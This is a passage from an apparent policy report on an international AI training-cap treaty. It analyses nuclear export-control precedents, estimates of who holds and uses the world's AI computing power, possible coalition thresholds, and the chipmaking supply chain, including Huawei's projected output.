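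New suppliers can also appear. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network had parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates. Neither country belonged to the group. Both are now partner hosts for American AI chips.

Members also made exceptions when their interests changed. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 inspection rule. China kept supplying reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the group allowed this. Commercial interests also weakened CoCom, the informal committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. In the early 1980s, a Japanese firm and a Norwegian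 firm secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for machining submarine propellers.

These groups made bombs slower and more expensive to acquire without waiting for reluctant states to join. They were much better at controlling new purchases than at dealing with what a state already had or could make. The same limits would apply to a coalition of AI chip suppliers. Uranium ore turned out to be easy to replace, so the coalition's strength would depend on how long outsiders took to replace its chips.

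### Whom to name

Listing the required states ensures that no listed state has to accept the obligation before its listed rivals do. Neither a simple numerical threshold nor a supplier group can ensure this, and it matters most for a cap on AI training.

However, each listed state can demand concessions or simply wait. China won a concession in 1996. After Ramaker had declared the negotiations over, the United States agreed to reopen the text and make on-site inspections harder to approve, because it feared that China would not sign otherwise. India, which had asked for a timetable for nuclear disarmament and got nothing, was furious.

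How much a veto harms a treaty depends on what the treaty could achieve without the state that holds it. If a training cap would fail anyway without the United States or China, naming them gives them little power they do not already have. But a cap could work without a state that has few chips and no chokepoint, so naming that state creates a veto where there was none, as happened with Egypt, Iran and North Korea. Negotiators of an AI treaty would be similarly tempted to lengthen the list, because a treaty that named only two or three powers would look like a private bargain between them.

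Drafters can also limit how long a veto lasts. Under Ramaker's fallback, the listed states could have held up the test ban for about five years. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone sets strict conditions for taking effect but lets each state that ratifies waive them and be bound at once. Australia suggested such a waiver for the test ban, but other delegations thought it unsuitable for a treaty that relied on a shared monitoring system.

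Neither device would make a training cap work if a leading AI power refused to join, because few of that power's rivals would agree to be bound without it. Both would suit duties that are useful at low coverage, such as reporting large chip purchases or admitting inspectors. A treaty could bring those duties into force after a few ratifications and delay only the cap until the named states ratify.

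## Where AI computing power is, who owns it and which developers use it

Treaty drafters need to know who has the chips before they can name the states whose membership is essential, or require members to hold a minimum combined share of world computing power, as the Montreal Protocol did with ozone-depleting chemicals. No government publishes a full count. Epoch AI has made the most complete estimates, and all of them attribute most of the world's AI computing power to the United States. Estimates of China's share range from about 5 to 18 per cent, depending on what the researchers count.

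### Counting by location

In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and about 18 per cent in the rest of the world. Researchers can trace chips through customs records because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips (join the processor to its memory) in Taiwan, then export almost every one. They then add the chips that China makes for itself.

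The American share is growing. In the first half of 2026, the United States took 78 per cent of the world's new AI computing power, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, nearly twice its share of computing power, because its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips, partly because of export controls. A treaty that counted chips instead of computing power would almost double China's weight.

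Figures like these go out of date quickly. The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter doubles about every nine months, so chips less than a year old make up roughly 60 per cent of the world's stock. A treaty that relied on last year's figures would leave out all of those chips. If the United States kept taking 78 per cent of new capacity, its share of the total would rise from 72 to about 76 per cent within a year.

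Customs records show where a server crossed a border, which may not be where it runs now. Examples include the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures and a stockpile in Hong Kong. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage there. Beijing had let some H200s into the mainland but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so the stockpile is equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, or about 3 per cent of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Hong Kong is part of China but is a separate customs territory, so a treaty would have to specify whether those chips count as China's. It would also have to specify whether chips in storage count at all.

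Inspectors also need to know which buildings to visit. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China. Together they came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or some 27 per cent of the computing power deployed worldwide. The percentage is rough because it seems to compare unfinished sites with chips already in use. Even so, inspectors who visited all these sites would probably see no more than about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and would have to look for the rest in smaller or less conspicuous places.

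China's sites are also smaller. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### The older cluster data

Before the customs data came out, the usual figures for shares of the world's AI computing power were 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. These figures are for May 2025 and come from Epoch AI's list of individual AI supercomputers, or clusters. Germany, Japan and France, which had long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also puts the US share at roughly 75 per cent.

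The list covers only about 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, an anonymous online comparison of the two countries. A sample that small can still give the right shares if each country's clusters are equally likely to be on it. Otherwise, it shows little more than a minimum share for each country. For example, if the list contained 15 per cent of the world's computing power and three-quarters of that was American, the United States would have at least 11 per cent of the world total, but the other 85 per cent could be anywhere.

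China's clusters are probably harder to find than American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the list's coverage was limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. But the customs data, which should capture far more of the world's chips, put China's share at about 10 per cent, below the list's 15 per cent. The list probably missed even more American hardware, because cloud companies spread a lot of it over data centres that nobody reports as a single supercomputer. The two counts also cover different periods, and American purchases have grown faster since.

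The list was also sensitive to small changes. In March 2025, it included about 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of almost eight to one, but the shares for May imply five to one. The real ratio cannot have changed that much in two months, so the difference must come from which systems the researchers had found and how they counted them. A treaty threshold that depended on such a list could be met or missed because of one newly discovered data centre.

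### Counting by owner

Epoch AI works out who owns the world's AI chips by taking estimates of how many each designer sold and dividing them among the buyers, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the five.

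Other American cloud companies raise the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the main American cloud providers account for 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, or 80 per cent.

A rough check supports that figure. It assumes that American companies own 48 per cent of the computing power outside the United States and China, the same share that Richardson and colleagues found for data centre projects abroad. That would add about 9 points to the 72 per cent on American soil, for a total of 81. The agreement may be partly luck, since the 48 per cent is rough.

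Counting by owner is useful for a treaty because a few companies under one government hold most of the records. But the shares are based on estimates, and the errors can be larger than a whole country's holdings. Epoch AI's estimate for Google-designed chips ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and that difference of 1.4 million is greater than the total for Chinese companies in the same data.

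### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, which it estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 10 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide, the same as the customs figure.

The match is less reassuring because the range is so wide. Smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share from just over 5 per cent to nearly 7 per cent at the low end and about 13 per cent at the high end. Epoch AI drew its evidence on chips diverted from other countries mostly from public indictments and journalism, so the estimate extrapolates from the cases that prosecutors and reporters uncovered.

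Estimates by the think tank CNAS and by ChinaTalk are somewhat lower than Epoch AI's, although each median falls well within the other's range. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, about as many as one or two of the biggest AI supercomputers contained in early 2026. Grunewald and Fist earlier estimated that over 100,000 chips went to China in 2024 alone. These are counts of chips, not H100-equivalents, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's figures.

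The smuggled chips made up 1.5 to 8 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If inspectors could not find any of them, even a treaty that every state had joined would cover only 92 to 98.5 per cent, so it could fail to meet a rule requiring 95 per cent of the world's computing power to be verifiably covered.

### Counting by user

Neither of these measures includes the chips that Chinese developers rent in other countries. When Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, American export controls generally permitted such rentals, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that these rentals could amount to between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents.

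The upper figure is a limit, not an estimate, since it would mean that Chinese developers were using more than half of the main American cloud companies' AI chips. The lower figure is still substantial, at about the same size as the median estimate for smuggling. Adding the lower rental figure and the median smuggling estimate to the chips that Chinese companies own legally gives China about 12 per cent of the world's computing power by use. With rentals at the upper limit, China's share would exceed 50 per cent. If the cloud companies track these rentals, they do not publish the figures and apparently do not give them to the American government either.

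This range matters less for a coalition's coverage than its width suggests. A rented chip stays in its owner's building, and the owner can cut the customer off. If the host state or the owner's home state belongs to the coalition, the chip counts as residual compute only if nobody checks what the customer does with it. A treaty could close most of that gap by requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers, which is much easier than finding smuggled hardware.

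The United States has begun to restrict these rentals on its own. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, describes it as one of three moves that month, along with moves against smuggling and against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the restrictions work, the count by user will move closer to the count by location, and Chinese developers will depend more on Huawei's chips.

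### How much each coalition would cover

These figures can be used to calculate how much computing power different coalitions would cover. Only the shares for the United States and China rest on direct estimates. The ranges for the larger coalitions are mathematical limits, running from the case where the added states have none of the remaining computing power to the case where they have all of it.

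| Coalition | By location, added since 2022 | By owner, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% | About 80% |
| Core allies | 72–90% (weak) | 80–95% (weak) |
| Core allies and partner hosts | 72–90% (weak) | 80–95% (weak) |
| Core allies, partner hosts and China | 82–100% (weak) | 85–100% (weak) |

The true values are inside the ranges. Japan, South Korea, Britain and other allies certainly have some AI chips, so the core allies must be above 72 per cent by location. India and other states outside the groups also have some, so the core allies and partner hosts together must be below 90 per cent. The largest gap in the table is how the 18 per cent divides between allies and partner hosts. That split could also change quickly, because partner hosts such as the UAE are building large data centres. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue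 that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

The division of computing power between allies and partner hosts matters only if a treaty needs between 72 and 90 per cent of the world's total. In that range, it determines whether a Western-led coalition could reach the threshold without the Gulf states and Malaysia. The United States can meet any lower threshold by itself, and no combination of allies and partners can meet a higher one without China.

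The two columns also differ in what members would have to do. To reach 80 per cent by ownership, the United States would need to enforce the treaty on American companies' machines in other countries, whose governments might object. If those governments joined, the machines would be on member territory and the problem would disappear. Partner hosts could therefore contribute more to the coalition's enforcement than to its computing power, especially since some are also on the smuggling routes.

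### Applying the treaty formulas

The test from the Kyoto Protocol also applies here. A state is pivotal if, after any other refusals, the treaty cannot meet its threshold without that state's share.

If AI computing power is counted by location, the United States would meet Montreal's two-thirds threshold alone. No coalition could meet it without the United States, because the rest of the world together has 28 per cent. The result is the same with a threshold of 55 per cent, as in Kyoto and Paris, or 40 per cent, as in the Hong Kong Convention's fleet requirement. Montreal also required eleven ratifications, but the United States and ten states with no AI chips could meet both conditions.

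If the threshold were above 28 per cent, the United States, which has most of the chips, could prevent the treaty from taking effect. A lower threshold would remove that veto, but the treaty could then take effect without the United States.

If drafters count AI computing power by location, China has about 10 per cent, so a coalition can meet a threshold of up to about 90 per cent without it. Counting by owner or by developer moves that limit up or down.

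| What the treaty counts as China's | China's share | China is pivotal above |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that Chinese companies own legally | Just over 5% | About 95% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips (median estimate) | About 9% | About 91% |
| Computing power in China, from customs data | About 10% | About 90% |
| Owned, smuggled and rented (median smuggling, lowest rental) | About 12% | About 88% |
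| Owned and smuggled (highest smuggling estimate) | About 13% | About 87% |
| Number of AI chips, whatever their power | About 18% | About 82% |

By every measure in the table, a two-thirds rule would let the treaty take effect without China. The United States would gain little from a training cap that bound it but not China, so it would probably ratify only if China did, regardless of the rule.

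A very high threshold would make China's ratification necessary, but it could also give smaller states a veto. At 95 per cent, any state with more than 5 per cent of the world's computing power could block the treaty, and the 18 per cent outside the United States and China could contain up to three such states. Refusals also add up, as they did with the Kyoto Protocol. If China refused to join a treaty with an 85 per cent threshold, the other states could reach at most 90 per cent, so any of them with more than 5 per cent could hold out for concessions.

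Another option is to name the United States and apply the two-thirds rule only to computing power outside it, which is 28 per cent of the world total. China has about 10 of those 28 percentage points, or 36 per cent, which is less than three points above the third it needs for a veto. On the ownership figures, China's legal holdings are only about a quarter of the computing power that American cloud companies do not own, so it would lose that veto. China's veto would then depend on whether the treaty counted smuggled chips, which its government would have strong reason to deny having.

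Naming both states in the treaty would be simpler and would not require an accurate count of computing power. A threshold based on shares of computing power would be more useful for the other members. A treaty could require both named states to join, along with states holding, say, half of the remaining computing power, so that the two could not bring it into force alone.

### Counting frontier developers

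In early December 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took all ten top places in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth. On that evidence, there are only three frontier developers, all American. Gul (2026) also counts three American champions in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, but contrasts them with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers strong enough to influence the whole market.

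The gap between Chinese and American models has widened. MiniMax-M4 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 18 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January, the best Chinese and American models were four points apart. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, which gives 60 per cent of its weight to unpublished questions and 55 per cent to complex tasks in which a model works as an agent. Huxiu considers Chinese models weaker at research and software engineering, so the new weights would hurt them.

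The gap is smaller on other measures. *US vs China* cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which put it at 2.7 percentage points on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences between models' answers. Two models can seem almost equally good in conversation and still differ greatly on a long piece of work. For an agreement about dangerous capabilities, the harder tests are probably the better guide, because governments worry about systems that can carry out long tasks without help.

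Parekh estimates that the American lead over China, previously three to six months, has grown to about nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end, while Finke puts the lead at seven months. If "frontier" means within a year of the best model, the leading Chinese developers still qualify, though a nine-month gap leaves them only about three months inside the limit.

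Counting all developers equally could give China too much influence. If a treaty needed two-thirds of all frontier developers to join, and defined them loosely enough to include even a dozen Chinese companies, China would have a veto and the United States, with three to five developers, would not. Governments could also gain influence by splitting companies up or funding new ones. A treaty that counts developers toward its threshold should therefore weight them by the computing power they use.

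On that measure, the United States is far ahead. The Institute for Progress estimated in December 2026 that the top five American developers had roughly ten times as much computing power as the top five Chinese ones. The American five would then hold about 91 per cent of the ten developers' combined computing power, and the Chinese five about 9 per cent. The American five could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. The Chinese five would be needed only if the threshold were above about 91 per cent, which is almost the same as the threshold at which China would be needed if computing power were counted by location.

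Gaps between individual developers can be larger. Huxiu cites a calculation that one developer, apparently OpenAI, has computing power equal to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. Dozens of Chinese developers share an already small national stock, so each has much less than the national total. The total still matters because the Chinese government could order them to pool their chips, or give most of the chips to one project.

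Chinese developers have also adapted to the shortage. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan says they concentrate on more efficient models, partly because they lack large-scale computing power and capital. A developer that gets more from each chip is more capable than its share of computing power implies. The nine-month lag is a more direct measure of capability. It is fairly short for developers with a tenth of the hardware, although distillation from American models is part of the reason.

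The United States and China also now account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, according to Poleg, who added it up by the country of the organisations that built the models. The database includes only models for which someone could estimate the training compute, so a developer that trained a large model in secret would not appear in it. But no third country seems to have a developer that is close to the frontier and open about its work.

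This leaves a few governments and a larger number of companies. Three American companies rank at the top today, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent almost all of their computing power, mostly from the large cloud companies. An agreement could therefore reach them through their owners, their home government or their suppliers. In China, the leading developer has changed often enough that a treaty naming particular companies would soon be out of date, and only the Chinese government could bind whichever developer came next.

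## Which states control chipmaking

Counts of installed chips show who could train a large model today, but who could train one in a few years depends on who can make more chips. Far fewer states can make them than can run a data centre. Companies from the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan dominate AI chip production, while China is trying to build its own supply chain.

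### From design to finished chip

American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips. The four largest designers are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, or about 23 million H100-equivalents. All four rely on foundries, which are factories that make chips for other companies, to make their processors.

A foundry builds circuits on silicon discs called wafers, using lithography machines that print each layer's pattern with light. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do the arithmetic, into the same area. Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a denser chip.

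The Dutch firm ASML has a monopoly on the most precise lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) count more than 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 suppliers to ASML in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ASML also has 98.7 per cent of the market for the previous generation, immersion DUV machines, which focus deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. Foundries can use these machines to make 7 nm chips by printing the same chip layer in several passes.

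The Taiwanese foundry TSMC took 72.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4. Those figures include cheap chips for televisions and cars, so they understate TSMC's share of AI processor manufacturing. But TSMC has rivals even at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) lists an AI chip for Nvidia among Samsung's recent orders.

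The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked to supply data quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung 50 and 33 per cent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, and the American firm Micron 18 per cent (figures are rounded). SK Hynix had 64 per cent a year earlier, but Samsung gained more than SK Hynix lost, so South Korea's combined share rose slightly.

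In the last stage, packaging, TSMC joins the processor to its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four American designers use 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's capacity for this work.

| Stage | Leading firms | Latest figure | China's own capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (US) | Nvidia ships about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei | Huawei, Cambricon and others |
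| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All commercial machines | Prototype parts |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 98.7% of the market | First machines in production |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | TSMC has 72.5% of foundry revenue | SMIC, at 5–7 nm |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% | CXMT and XMC, in small amounts |
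| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | US designers use 80–85% of its capacity | Long experience with simpler packaging |

### Why the shares cannot be added

The production stage with the least capacity limits how many chips the world can make. In late 2024 that stage was packaging. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and in 2025 memory became the limit.

The same rule determines what outsiders can make if a coalition stops selling to them. Suppose the world can handle 100 chips a year at each of four stages, and three different coalitions hold the following shares.

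| Coalition | Lithography | Fabrication | Memory | Packaging | Average | Chips outsiders can make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| C | 60% | 70% | 98% | 72% | 75% | 2 |

Coalition B has by far the highest average share but is the worst at denying chips to others. Outsiders' potential output is 100 minus the coalition's largest share of any stage, so controlling all of one stage denies them more than controlling nine-tenths of every stage. The coalition's own output depends on its smallest share, so Coalition A, which can stop everyone else from making chips, can't make any itself.

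States outside the coalition could build a lot of computing power with ten per cent of world output. Nvidia's and Google's chips will probably add more than 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A tenth of that would be about 2.6 million a year, three times what Epoch AI expects from Huawei.

The example leaves out substitutes and stockpiles. An outsider without EUV can print chips with older machines, and one without HBM can use slower memory. Complete control of the best technology for a stage therefore makes outsiders' chips fewer and worse, but does not stop outsiders from making them.

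A stage of chipmaking stops being a chokepoint if one good supplier keeps selling. American rules restrict Lam Research, a California firm, from selling China the machines that etch vertical channels through stacked chips. Epoch AI notes that no such rule covers Tokyo Electron, Lam's Japanese competitor.

### Pivotal suppliers and large hosts

In a chip blockade, a state is pivotal if outsiders could make many more advanced chips with its help. Taiwan is the most pivotal by that test. If TSMC took their orders, outsiders would not need their own EUV machines, foundries or packaging plants. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC made nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, despite American export controls. Huawei obtained at least some of them through a front company.

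South Korea is pivotal because its firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply to it, its AI chip output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, but the figure roughly indicates how much Huawei could produce if the South Korean government let its firms sell to Huawei freely.

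Dutch machines would help China more slowly, because a foundry has to install and learn to use them, but over time they would remove the main limit on how powerful Chinese chips can be. Since 2019, the Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China at the US government's urging, but it still licenses exports of some immersion DUV models. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024.

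The United States has the leading designers and several of the largest toolmakers. It also claims authority over foreign products that contain American technology, so it can pressure the other suppliers. Japan controls fewer complete stages of chipmaking, but its toolmakers can often replace American ones. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, argues that American controls cannot fully work while Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling China tools, parts and servicing.

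Outsiders need every stage of chipmaking, so losing one of these five states might not end the blockade. For example, even with ten times as much memory, Huawei would still produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, because its processors would be weaker. Losing Taiwan would do the most damage because TSMC both makes and packages chips.

The United States is the only state that is both a pivotal supplier for chipmaking and a fast-growing host of computing power. McGuire calculates that 35,000 chips that Washington planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 matched half of Huawei's production in China that year. But the UAE makes none of the critical components and needs the suppliers' consent for every expansion. A treaty threshold based only on installed computing power would not account for that dependence.

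One remedy is a separate threshold for chipmaking, like the Hong Kong Convention's threshold for ship-recycling capacity. The supplier states could also act together without a treaty, as nuclear exporters did, and the United States has begun to organise some of them through a pact called Pax Silica.

### What outsiders can withhold

China can retaliate against export restrictions. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets and lasers of chipmaking machines, and produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips. In autumn 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. China soon announced broad controls on rare earths, and the two governments then suspended both measures. Feith says the Trump administration shelved its rule because of China's threats, leaving blacklisted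 firms free to buy through their subsidiaries.

Rare-earth controls also hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers, so China can use them to harm an AI coalition well beyond its chip industry. But other countries have deposits and could build refineries to reduce their dependence on China. That would take years and a lot of money, but it would be much easier than copying an EUV machine. Controls on materials are probably more useful for making a coalition hesitate than for stopping its chip production for long.

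Chinese customers also matter to the firms that would have to give them up. China provided about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). For Besi, another Dutch firm, which makes chip-bonding machines, the share reached 45 per cent in late 2025. A supplier state would therefore lose exports by joining the coalition, while a state that only hosts data centres may lose very little.

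### How much China can make by itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their total computing power is only 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the AI computing power China produces, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

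Much of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory, as Epoch AI's breakdown shows.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the units and about 40 per cent of the computing power. Half of the units have slower memory, and Huawei designed them for one stage of running a finished model, in which processing speed matters more than memory speed. Counting these units in H100-equivalents probably overstates their usefulness for training.

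Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied on Chinese HBM alone, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. The estimate is uncertain, but even at the extremes Nvidia would make more than twenty times as many as Huawei.

The reason for the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei changes from 2026 to 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 to 1. By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 to 1, but its advantage per gigabyte rises to 9 to 1, for a total gap of about 100 to 1. South Korea's control of memory therefore matters most now, and Dutch and Taiwanese control of denser processors will matter more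 as Chinese memory improves.

Two other estimates are similarly low. Feith reports that the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. That is 1 to 2 per cent, a share that is low partly because the comparison includes all American output, not only Nvidia's. In December 2025, McGuire deliberately used generous assumptions of two million Huawei chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent.

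Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM may even be too high. Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM.

### The case for a faster catch-up

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. To be generous, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many, though with a great deal of foreign memory and many processors from TSMC.

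Chinese memory production is also growing fast. CXMT, the country's largest maker of DRAM (the ordinary memory from which HBM is built), raised its share of the world DRAM market from 4 to 10 per cent in a year, according to Counterpoint Research. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 613 per cent higher than a year earlier. Much of that increase came from higher prices, since the whole market had grown by 385 per cent in the year to the second quarter.

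Huawei now expects to have its Ascend 960DT chip ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to another Global Times report, *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a memory design with twice as many data connections in a given area as Korean chips now in mass production. Neither announcement shows how many units Chinese factories can make, and a faster processor adds little to total output while memory is the limit.

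A breakthrough would matter most in lithography. Based on ASML's history, Low and colleagues estimated that Chinese-made immersion DUV machines would be in large-scale use in the mid-2030s, with EUV machines following in the late 2030s. They cite a much faster forecast from the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who expects fully Chinese DUV machines and early EUV machines by 2030. In July 2026, a month after their paper was published, The Straits Times reported that a Shanghai company had begun mass production of immersion DUV machines and planned to deliver them to major chipmakers within the year.

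If those machines work well, the forecast for DUV is probably too slow. But foundries can take years to adopt a new machine. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with them only in 2019. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean specialist, who said that China had announced an earlier DUV machine some years ago and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Jo also reports that a Chinese start-up has built a prototype EUV light source and promises a commercial version in three to five years. Experts doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade.

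Huawei works around lithography limits by stacking two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Chinese firms are experienced at packaging, and American export controls don't cover most of the machines needed to bond the layers. The main maker of machines that bond whole wafers, EV Group, is Austrian, and Austria is neutral and therefore outside the core allies. A coalition that wanted to close this route would need Austria, even though choosing members by computing power or military alliances would leave it out.

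But stacking gets much harder as chips get larger. Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of small phone processors are free of defects. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of the largest AI processors would work. A stack needs two good layers, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1 per cent of the AI ones. Huawei plans to use the method in phones first and in AI chips from 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack denser layers.

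In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grows eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but 60 to 90 per cent of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

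Although the comparison with Nvidia matters most in a race, China's absolute output matters more for a training cap, because members would not be using their extra chips to train larger models. China is unlikely to match American output by 2030 on any of these estimates, but by then it could make enough chips each year to defeat a cap without anyone's permission.

### New chips and old ones

Controlling chipmaking does not shut down chips that are already installed, so an outsider's existing stock loses importance only as fast as the rest of the world adds new chips.

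Epoch AI reports that new capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the world's total stock will grow at about the same rate, and chips installed today will make up 40 per cent of it after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. If chipmakers kept output at today's level instead, the figures would be about 52, 35 and 27 per cent.

Sales in 2026 fit the faster path. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Nvidia should add 23 million in 2026, and Google's chips added about 3 million in the second and third quarters alone. The total at the end of 2026 should therefore be at least 46 million, and chips sold before 2026 would make up no more than 43 per cent of it.

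An outsider's share of the world's computing power can shrink even as its own computing power grows. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 per cent of the world's total. If it got no more foreign chips and added only the 1.1 million that its own firms are expected to make in 2026, its computing power would grow by about half, but its share would fall to about 6 per cent of a world total of 50 million. A shrinking outsider share therefore protects the members' lead but does not stop the outsider from exceeding a fixed training cap. If the members agreed to stop making AI chips, the outsider's share would not shrink.

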